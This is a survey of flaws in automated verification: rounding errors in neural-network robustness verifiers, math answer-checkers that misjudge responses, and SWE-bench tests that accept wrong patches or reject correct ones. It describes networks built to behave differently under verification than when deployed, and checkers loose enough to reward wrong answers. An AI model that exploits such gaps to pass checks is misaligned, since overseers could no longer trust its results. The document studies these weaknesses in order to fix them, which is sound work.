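Outward rounding would have worked if the verifier had used the network's order of additions and numerical precision. Since 2^53 + 1 rounds down to 2^53 and up to 2^53 + 2, the bounds on 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 are 0 and 2, and the interval [0, 2] contains the result under any rounding rule. But the order is often unknown or variable, and there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers in pairs. Szász and colleagues argue that this is one reason practical soundness is considerably harder to compute.

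Their attacks used purpose-built networks and worked on every verifier they tested. Each network contained a part that responds to the deployment environment, for example to the order or numerical precision of the operations. The network could behave well in the calculation that the verifier analysed and differently once deployed. The attacks establish that none of these verifiers is practically sound, but because the networks were designed to expose rounding, the results are weak evidence of how often a verifier errs on a network that nobody has tampered with.

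### Conservative rounding and exact solvers

Some verifiers do account for the network's own rounding by adding an allowance at each step. Jia and Rinard warn that the allowance is valid only for particular ways of running the network. Switching to the Winograd method or a 16-bit format would void the guarantee or require a new analysis. They therefore want developers to state which implementations a certificate covers.

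The hardware a verifier runs on also matters. PyRAT is one of the few verifiers that round outwards, but Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that its graphics-processor version uses PyTorch, which doesn't let users control the direction of rounding. This version is faster but lacks the guarantee of the slower one. When Tsao and Talbot presented their work at a workshop in July 2026, they were building a solver that rounds outwards on a graphics processor.

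Exact solvers would remove rounding from the verifier but not from the network. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that could run a network exactly, and they doubted that exact solving would be fast enough. They also rejected the simple fix of verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because a network's weights can magnify a rounding error by any amount.

### Checking the code itself

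One can give a network's C code to a general program verifier that applies the rules of floating-point arithmetic, instead of modelling the network as a formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks, with 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and a wrong one on 3%. They returned no verdict on the rest, usually because they ran out of time or memory or did not support some feature of the code.

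About a fifth of the verdicts were therefore wrong. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 reported a violation that did not exist, which makes them false negatives here. The other ten, all from the tool PeSCo, were false positives. One cause was that a tool may have no definition for mathematical functions such as tanh. The team eliminated nearly all of two tools' wrong verdicts on the affected tasks by supplying explicit code for these functions, but two other tools then made more mistakes.

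ESBMC was the best of the tools that made no errors, with 162 correct verdicts. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified. It could handle only small networks and solved none of the tasks based on trained networks of 64 to 512 neurons from a verification competition.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

In fixed-point arithmetic, a program stores each value as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as no sum overflows. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks for processors that have only integer arithmetic. Their encoding follows the network's operations bit by bit, so the theorem is about the numbers the processor should produce.

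Jia and Rinard describe a variant for floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact product of an activation and a weight, and every sum of such products, is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If that combined step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

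The drawback is that developers have to deploy a different network. Converting a trained network to lower-precision numbers can change some of the labels it assigns, so a certificate for the original does not apply to the new one. A proof about the converted network still assumes that the processor and software implement the integer operations as described.

### Certification under floating-point execution

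*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a more general answer for ordinary 32-bit networks. Lipschitz-based certification uses a number L that limits how fast the winning label's lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead at x is more than L × ε, no image within ε of x can have a different label, at least in exact arithmetic.

Rounding breaks this argument, because it can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and subtracts two allowances, one for rounding at x and one for rounding at any other image within ε:

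lead at x − L × ε − (allowance at x) − (allowance within ε) > 0

For example, suppose the lead is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. That leaves 0.50 − 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 for rounding. The image passes if each rounding allowance is 0.001 and fails if each is 0.1. The method also checks that no input within ε of the image can cause an overflow.

The allowance covers every order of addition without listing them. It uses a standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products, which is about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the format's largest relative rounding error. For 512 products, the bound is about 0.003% of that sum in 32-bit arithmetic and about 28% in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's method certified nothing in the 16-bit format.

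At 32 bits, fewer inputs are certified. The table shows the percentage of test images (or, for HIGGS, particle-physics records) certified under three assumptions. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the allowances.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding allowed for | Allowances tightened by measurement |
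|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have many more pixel values than those in EMNIST-ByClass. This makes the inputs large compared with ε, and the rounding allowance grows with the inputs. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture.

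ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, lost far more. In its 32-bit configuration, it verified 90.46% of MNIST images, counting only correctly labelled ones, and at most 0.02% of the images in each of four other sets. The comparison is Murray's own, but ERAN had the easier task of covering a smaller set of changes around each image.

The theory still assumes that rounding is standard and that activation functions do not round, so it covers ReLU but not tanh. It does not cover operations that hardware fuses together or special low-precision accelerators. Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines with no proof, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. The networks are also small by current standards. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking that someone else has run a network correctly, calls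 it impractical to carry rounding bounds through a deep model and instead bounds each operation separately.

### How often ordinary networks are affected

Nobody seems to have measured a false-positive rate for robustness verifiers on ordinary networks and inputs. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had occasionally seen wrong results from MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, on large benchmarks, but they give no rate. Tsao and Talbot report unsound verdicts from several current verifiers, but their evidence is preliminary and comes from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark whose networks encode logical formulas rather than being trained on data.

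Murray comes closest to a measurement. He ran a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic on three normally trained networks at the usual values of ε. He then searched around every test image it had certified, more than 20,000 in all, and found no false certificates. False certificates existed for the same networks, but only at distances of about two millionths or less.

He then altered the three networks so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier's assessment of it hardly changed. The same search now refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search can miss counterexamples, so these figures are minimums, and finding no false certificates for the normal networks does not prove that there were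 none. The contrast still suggests that false certificates are rare at 32 bits unless someone has tampered with the weights. If so, most of the certificates that Murray's stricter check rejects for normal networks were probably correct, and rejecting them is a false negative.

Manino and colleagues found a small number of errors in the other direction when they translated competition networks into C and reran the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had reported. For 2 of the 208 properties judged unsafe, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. They could not check the "safe" verdicts this way, because those come with no counterexample to run.

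Both results are for 32-bit arithmetic, but many networks now run in 16 bits or fewer. When Murray ran his three normal networks in 16-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates at distances of roughly 0.0004 to 0.009. These distances are thousands of times larger than at 32 bits, but still well below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which people usually certify these networks.

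## Checkers that compare an answer with a key

Programs that mark mathematical answers have to deal with rounding, but many of their mistakes arise because people and models write the same answer in different ways. Suppose a problem asks for the solutions of x² − 2x − 18 = 0 and the key is "1 ± √19". A model writes half a page of algebra and ends with "1 + √19, 1 − √19". To accept this correct response, a checker has to find the answer in the text, ignore differences that don't matter and recognise that both expressions stand for the same two numbers.

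### Extract, normalise, compare

*Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images and text, describes a typical rule-based checker. The checker first looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" and extracts the text that follows. Checkers for mathematics often look instead for `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around the answer in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas.

Extraction assumes that the response contains one marked answer and that this is the model's final answer. A correct response without a marker therefore fails. If there are two marked answers, the verdict depends on which one the program takes. A program that instead searches the whole response for the key would accept a response that reaches the right number halfway but concludes something else. The rules in *AutoVerifier* (2026), a method for building answer checkers, reject such responses or abstain.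 Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The checker then normalises the extracted text, since differences in formatting would otherwise cause false negatives. The one in *Omni-R1* removes differences in whitespace and punctuation, along with phrases such as "Answer is". This assumes that the removed text has no mathematical meaning, which can be false even for a comma. Commas separate thousands in "1,000", mark the decimal point in much of Europe and separate the items in a list. A program that deletes them turns the list "1,3" into 13. Removing too much causes false positives. For example, deleting units lets "18.8" match the key "18.8°", which is probably intended, but it also lets "5 metres" match "5 kilometres".

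Finally, the checker compares the two cleaned-up answers. There are three common methods:

- Comparing characters assumes that there is only one way to write the answer. "2/1" fails against "2:1", and a correct list fails if its items are in a different order from the key.
- Comparing numbers means evaluating both answers and accepting if they are close enough. This assumes that each answer is a single number and that a small difference comes from rounding, not from a mistake.
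- Symbolic comparison uses an algebra program such as SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal. It can establish that log 2 / (log 2 − log 3) equals −ln 2 / (ln 3 − ln 2). It assumes that the program parses both expressions as their authors meant them, that it can finish the algebra, and that the question asked only for the right value. The last assumption fails if the question was to factorise x² − 1. A response that merely repeats "x² − 1" is equal to the key, (x − 1)(x + 1).

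The checker in *Omni-R1* first compares answers numerically, then symbolically if the answer contains a formula, and then by a cautious comparison of text. Its designers wanted above all to avoid false positives. Rule-based checkers generally do avoid them in mathematics, but they produce false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers, and far more in general science.

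### Rewriting the key

Measuring false negatives requires answers that are certainly correct. In a September 2026 audit, Xin made such answers by rewriting keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. The checker then compared each rewritten key with the original. Any rejection was a false negative, so no person or stronger model had to judge the answer. Other rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, for example by changing a number by one, so any acceptance was a false positive.

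Of the 4,990 reference answers Xin used, 2,990 came from existing sets of mathematics problems. Xin generated the other 2,000 because some forms are rare in those sets. For example, only 0.1% of the existing answers used set or interval notation. Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to the answers and ran four checkers on the results, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Each check ran in its own process with a five-second limit, so that crashes and timeouts could be counted separately from rejections.

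Two of the four checkers were configurations of math-verify, a library from Hugging Face. By default it looks for LaTeX, but it can also look for plain expressions such as "1/2". The third, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, cleans up both answers and compares the text. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy.

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, so the number of rewrites differs between checkers. The last column of the table gives each of the four checkers' acceptance rate on the same 31,266 rewrites, calculated from Xin's counts.

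| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | No verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | about 42% |

On identical inputs the range is about 42% to 87%, not the 53.8% to 95.2% that Xin reports for them. It is still very wide, and the two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. But the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade. Its lead came from leaving out sets and unreduced fractions, which it does not claim to handle and always rejected. The two are also almost level, at 87.8% and 88.3%, under Xin's scoring without the 2,000 generated answers.

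Xin concludes that the cascade and the normaliser fail for opposite reasons, because the cascade's failures were all crashes and the normaliser's were all wrong rejections. However, they fail on nearly the same answers, since the counts imply that the normaliser accepted practically none of the 3,967 rewrites on which the cascade crashed. If a training program gives no reward after a crash, the choice between the two makes little difference on these inputs. Counting crashes separately is still useful because a crash is visible, so someone can send the answer to another checker, whereas a wrong rejection looks like any other rejection.

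Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had attributed the rest to problems parsing LaTeX. But Xin found that whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures in math-verify's default configuration and 74.1% in its plain one. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when it ended with a full stop or a line break. The same causes accounted for 50.3% of failures for the string normaliser and only 17.5% for the cascade, which crashed mostly on unreduced fractions.

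These shares depend partly on what Xin chose to test, since half of the 31,266 rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. Rejection rates within each kind of rewrite are more informative. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 3% of all the others together, so it does have trouble with these formatting changes. But it also rejected 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, which contributed few failures only because there were few of them. The difference is much smaller for the plain configuration, which rejected 50.0% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 38% of the rest.

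These figures are not false-negative rates for ordinary responses because, as Xin notes, models do not produce the rewrites in equal proportions. For example, a model that never ends its boxed answer with a full stop would not trigger the most common failure.

### A tolerance of one in ten thousand

Xin also found a false positive that depends only on the size of the number. The cascade's numerical comparison allows a relative difference of one in ten thousand. For a positive key, it accepts an answer if

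|answer − key| ≤ key / 10,000.

If the key is 9,999, the permitted difference is 0.9999, so the checker rejects 10,000. If the key is 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For a key of one million, it accepts any answer within 100 of the key.

The test results match this calculation. In Xin's test, the cascade judged 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. It rejected all 1,081 with a key below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a key of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer they judged, whatever its size. The cascade's false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of keys in the sample that were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on problems whose answers are all below 10,000, and it could be 100% on counting problems with large answers.

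A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand suits physical measurements, where an error that small is usually rounding, but it doesn't suit counting problems, where 10,001 is as wrong as 20,000 if the key is 10,000. The tolerance can also be too strict. With a key of 600/7, or 85.7142..., it accepts 85.71 but rejects 85.7, which is correct if the question asks for one decimal place. A fixed tolerance can be too loose for small numbers. If the checker permits any difference up to 0.01, it accepts 0.002 when the key is 0.001.

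Requiring exact equality whenever the key is a whole number would remove the off-by-one error, but it would also reject 11.9999998 when the key is 12. A model might well report such a value after a numerical calculation. The right tolerance depends on what the question asks, so it cannot be determined from the key alone.

### The 38% in the TinyV study

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), unlike Xin's study, examined answers that a model had actually given. The team had a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek write four responses to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. They marked the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, and kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then compared each of these with the key. If both judged a response correct, the team counted it as a false negative.

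The two models agreed that 87,000 of the 226,000 responses (38.5%) were correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one wrong. This confirms that nearly all of the 87,000 were correct, but it does not measure how many correct responses the two models missed.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the key or the response. For example, the key to one problem was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as writing k < −5 where the key has the interval (−∞, −5). In CN_K12, one of the collections from which Big-Math draws its problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

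*TinyV* found that over 38% of the responses the checker rejected were correct. Its abstract says that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives", which is easily misread as a share of all responses or of the correct ones. Cai and colleagues describe the figure correctly in their text but present it as a false-negative rate in a diagram. Xin cites them for "false-negative rates near 38%" and calls the audit's own results a lower bound on that quantity, although those results have a different denominator.

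Calculating a false-negative rate also requires the number of correct responses that the checker accepted. Xu and colleagues don't report that number, but their set-up of four responses to each of 250,000 problems, a million in total, allows a rough estimate. If the 774,000 responses outside the study were all accepted and all correct, the false-negative rate was 87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000), or about 10%. The rate was higher if many of the 774,000 were wrong or had no box, but it would reach 38.5% only if the checker had accepted just 139,000 or so correct responses. A rate somewhat above 10% would be consistent with the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

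For the same checker, the share of rejections that are mistaken also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct responses (its false-negative rate) and every wrong one. If 800 of a model's 1,000 responses are correct, the checker rejects 80 correct and 200 wrong responses, so 29% of its rejections are mistaken. If a weaker model gets only 200 right, the checker rejects 20 correct and 800 wrong responses, so 2% of its rejections are mistaken.

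Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives against a third denominator, all responses, whether correct or not. The share was about 20% while they trained models on 5,000 difficult problems. This is much worse than the estimate for the whole collection, and one likely reason is that the team picked problems on which the checker had accepted just one of the DeepSeek model's four responses. A problem can have such a low pass rate because it is hard or because its key is in a form that the checker cannot match, so selecting difficult problems by pass rate will collect both kinds.

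The team's remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks responses the rule-based checker has rejected. The team trained it on 159,000 examples, half correct and half incorrect. It can accept correct answers that the first checker rejected, which matters for training because each false negative leaves a correct response unrewarded. But it doesn't recheck the responses that the first checker accepted, so it cannot remove a false positive, and it adds one whenever it accepts an incorrect response.

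### When the key is wrong

If the key is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly rejects every correct response and accepts any response that contains the same mistake as the key. These errors are systematic because the checker compares every response to the problem with the same key.

A one-character error in the key can make a checker reject a correct answer. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark for symbolic mathematics, describes a problem from the older OlympiadBench that asks for y as a function of x, given log₂ x − 2 log₂ y = 2. The worked solution correctly gives y = ½√x, but the final answer in the key is "½, √x", with a stray comma that turns one expression into a list of two. A rule-based checker therefore rejects a response that agrees with the worked solution.

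*ASyMOB* cites earlier work that found labelling and formatting errors in up to 5–10% of the items in mathematical benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that wanted to train a model on deliberately bad labels and made them from answers that had been marked wrong. But 16.4% of these answers were correct, and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

The rate was much higher in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a researcher several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026),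 it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, or 42%.

Misread answers probably explain few of these errors. For each FrontierMath problem, a model submits a short Python function that returns an object of a stated type, often a whole number or a SymPy expression, so the checker does not have to extract a final answer from a paragraph or parse LaTeX.

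The 42% counts faulty problems, so it is not a false-negative rate either. The fault may lie in the question instead of the key. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new version changed problem statements as well as evaluation procedures. If a statement omits an assumption, a model may still guess it and match the key. A wrong key also does not change the score of a model that could not have solved the problem anyway.

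Some of the faults apparently lowered models' scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Both results would be expected if wrong keys had been rejecting correct answers from all the models. Clearer questions and the removal of unsolvable ones could also have raised the scores, so the increase does not measure the effect of wrong keys alone.

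### Defects and choices about format

Some rejections are plainly defects. No reasonable question treats a full stop after a fraction as part of the answer, so a checker that rejects "½." for "½" is faulty. In other cases the developers have made a choice. Xin found large differences between checkers on such inputs and did not count them as errors:

| Form of the correct answer | math-verify, LaTeX | math-verify, plain | String normaliser |
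|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 75.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
| In scientific notation | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a unit after it | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| After "The answer is" | 39.6% | 28.2% | 48.9% |

The figures are acceptance rates. The string normaliser rejects every boxed answer because it does no extraction and is designed to run after another program has removed the box. Running it on raw responses therefore gives a false negative for every correct boxed answer. Xin points out that these differences between checkers are undocumented.

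Whether a rejection counts as a defect can therefore depend on what the developers promised. Three of the four checkers failed on every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Xin's audit counts this as a defect in the cascade, whose developers claim it handles such fractions, but not in the string normaliser or the plain configuration of math-verify, whose developers make no such claim. Xin calls these assignments a judgement and published them so that others can dispute them. They are a fair way to decide whose software needs fixing, but all three checkers produced the same false negative for a person who only wants to know whether the model found the right number.

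The same rejection would be correct if the question had asked for a fraction in lowest terms. *CoSineVerifier* (2025), on checking answers to scientific questions, classifies violations of a required format separately from rounding errors and from defective questions or keys. *AutoVerifier* makes a similar distinction in its rules, which normalise an answer but keep any constraint the task imposes, such as a unit.

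A checker needs access to the question to apply such a distinction, and many checkers don't have it. In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, a verifier compares the response with the key, and the question is an optional input. No program can tell from "12/36" and "1/3" alone whether the question required lowest terms. Some of the 87,000 false negatives in the TinyV study raise the same doubt. The study's examples of wrongly rejected answers include 1.3% for a key of 1.27%, which is right or wrong depending on how much precision the question required.

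FrontierMath avoids much of this uncertainty by telling the model what type of object to return. With free-text answers, the score depends on the checker, so two published accuracies may differ because they were measured with different checkers. Xin therefore recommends that anyone who reports an accuracy also give the checker's name and version, its extraction settings and the version of the software it runs on.

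## Test suites that demand too little or too much

A checker can compare a mathematical answer with a single key, but a program has to work on every input it might receive, and a test suite can contain only some of them. Suppose a function takes one byte and returns one byte, and each of its 256 possible inputs has one correct output. Twenty tests fix the output for twenty inputs, but each of the other 236 inputs could still give any of 256 outputs. So 256^236 different functions pass all twenty tests, and only one of them is correct on every input.

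Testing works in practice because nobody writes functions at random. A program that handles twenty varied inputs correctly usually follows the right rule. False positives usually occur when a wrong program fails only on cases nobody thought to test, such as an empty list or a missing value.

A suite can also demand too much, even if it demands too little in other respects. A test has to call the candidate's code by some name, pass it arguments in some order and compare the result with an expected one. If the task never stated one of these details, a correct program that made a different choice fails the test, which is a false negative.

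### Where SWE-bench gets its tests

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the project's developers resolved the issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench then runs tests that the developers submitted with their own patch and that the agent never saw. It accepts the agent's patch only if the tests that failed on the original code now pass and those that passed still pass.

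Most studies use one of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) or SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or tests that would reject correct repairs.

The developers wrote their tests to confirm that their own patch worked, so they had little reason to guard against other, incorrect patches or to avoid names that appear only in their own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives this purpose as the reason such tests can be too strict. The same purpose can also make them too weak.

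### A missing test and an unstated name

Seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One issue was a request for the function to handle missing data. The developers' test used data with values missing from both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length.

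Suppose there are four pairs and the third lacks both values. Each list keeps three values, and the function continues. If the third pair lacks only its x, there are three x values and four y values, so the function stops with an error on the kind of data it was supposed to handle. The developers' test does not cover this case, so SWE-bench accepted the patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a test with gaps only in x, which the human patch passes and IBM's fails. The length check also misses the case where one pair lacks its x and a different pair lacks its y. Both lists then have three values, so no error appears, but the values no longer match up.

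Tests can also demand too much, as in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue reported that Pylint's component for drawing diagrams of a program's structure ignored type hints (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds). The human patch put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the new tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error before any test can check what its code does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example and calls such tests "narrow" because they enforce one particular implementation.

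OpenAI calls tests "wide" when they check behaviour that the task description leaves out. For example, the algebra program SymPy has a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. A developer fixed three issues with it at once and wrote tests for all three. The SWE-bench task quotes only the issue about the function missing the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. According to OpenAI, models often fix this issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

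### More tests for the same task

Yu, Zhu and colleagues built UTBoost to find tasks with missing tests. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model narrowed down where new tests belonged, from a few files to functions to lines, and then wrote them. UTBoost ran the new tests on the project with the human patch and again with an agent's patch that had passed the original suite. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

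They found 23 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 599 patches that passed the original tests for the 23 Lite tasks, and 170 of these (28.4%) failed the new tests. For the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 such patches (15.7%) failed.

These percentages apply only to tasks on which UTBoost had already found a problem. By the leaderboard scores in Yu and colleagues' paper, the 44 agents on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard had about 3,450 passing patches in total, so 170 wrong ones would be about 5% of them. That is a minimum, because UTBoost can miss gaps in the tests and cannot examine a task that no agent has passed.

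The team also found a fault in the checking program. SWE-bench identifies which tests passed by searching the test run's printed output. When an entry ran over two lines, the search could pick up the wrong line and record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors like this affected the recorded test lists of more than half the tasks in both subsets. With a corrected search program, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified changed from passing to failing. The new tests had also caught some of these, so the two corrections together removed 176 patches on Lite and 169 on Verified.

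The effect on scores was small. The top agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the second from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

### Comparing a patch with the human one

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, 68 patches (7.8%) broke something that the developers' fix did not. One patch changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data, and the existing function for decoding the old format could no longer read the result. Django already had a test for that function, but SWE-bench had not run it.

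The team built PatchDiff to find errors that no developer had written a test for. It records which functions call the code that a patch changed, then prompts a language model to write tests that pass with either the human's patch or the agent's and fail with the other. Because some tests give different results from run to run, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

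PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers judged 77 of the 260 by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy. When a certain option was off, the library rejected ordinary points with an error saying that their coordinates were imaginary. The human patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off. The agent's patch therefore allowed ordinary points, but also points with imaginary coordinates, which the library is supposed to reject.

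The 51 undecided cases are harder to interpret. One issue in the plotting library Matplotlib concerned a crash when users saved a figure to a file and loaded it again. The human patch keeps the figure's drawing surface accessible after loading, whereas the agent's patch leaves it empty. Wang and colleagues call the agent's approach common practice. The issue does not state which behaviour its author wanted, and no test can establish whether a patch is correct when the intended behaviour is unsettled.

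The team extended the sample to all 260 patches, added errors that only the developers' own tests had caught, and estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches were wrong. This estimate counts every undecided case as correct; if all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

### Tests built against plausible wrong patches

UTBoost and PatchDiff look for mistakes that agents have already made. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two UTBoost researchers, adds mistakes invented by a model.

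In the first stage, GPT-5 writes extra tests for each task and then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the human patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The program traces which lines of code the patch affects, and GPT-5 adds tests for lines no test has reached. But a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. The second stage therefore adapts mutation testing, which evaluates a suite by whether it catches deliberately planted faults. GPT-5 rewrites the human patch in ways that still pass the original tests, and each rewrite is classed as equivalent to the original or faulty by a majority of three model judgments. If an equivalent rewrite fails the new suite, some test is too strict and GPT-5 loosens it. If a faulty rewrite passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it.

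The team applied the new tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), from 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Most of the effect came from the simplest step, the first tests that GPT-5 wrote, before tracing or planted faults were added. Those tests alone lowered the average score by 10.3 points, and the complete method lowered it by 14.6.

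Yu and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on the same 11,041 patches. The tests rejected only 105 of them, across 10 tasks. UTBoost had reported 26 such tasks, but it used a different, earlier set of patches. A task counts as weak only if some patch passes the old tests and fails the new ones, so the number of weak tasks depends on the patches submitted as well as on the tests.

The studies use different denominators:

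| Check | Accepted patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, Lite | 599, on 23 tasks with known gaps | 170 wrong (28.4%) |
| UTBoost, Verified | 584, on 26 tasks with known gaps | 92 wrong (15.7%) |
| All developer tests, Verified | 877, from three agents | 68 wrong (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff, Verified | the same 877 | 260 behave differently (29.6%) |
| SWE-ABS, Verified | 11,041, from 30 agents | 2,184 rejected (19.8%) |

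These figures are shares of accepted patches, not of bad ones, so none is a false-positive rate. The last study's figure can be roughly converted to one. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were bad, and SWE-ABS was right that the 2,184 were bad too, then SWE-bench Verified accepted 2,184 of 6,143 bad attempts, or about 36%. The same calculation with Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% gives about 13%. The two studies examined different agents, but much of the gap may come from how each treats behaviour that the issue leaves unspecified.

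In an example from *SWE-ABS*, a Django issue asked for the framework to pass a password to the database program PostgreSQL through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The human patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches do not, but they work unless someone has entered the password as a number. The original test used the password "secret", so all 25 passed, and the new test rejects them. The new test can be seen as repairing a gap, if a competent programmer would have handled numeric passwords. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention them, so the test could also be called a wide test in OpenAI's sense.

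### OpenAI's two audits

The studies above began with patches that had passed, so they could find false positives but few false negatives. OpenAI's February 2026 audit instead covered 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and 7 had other faults. The announcement's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject working code, but its detailed account also counts misleading problem descriptions as faults.

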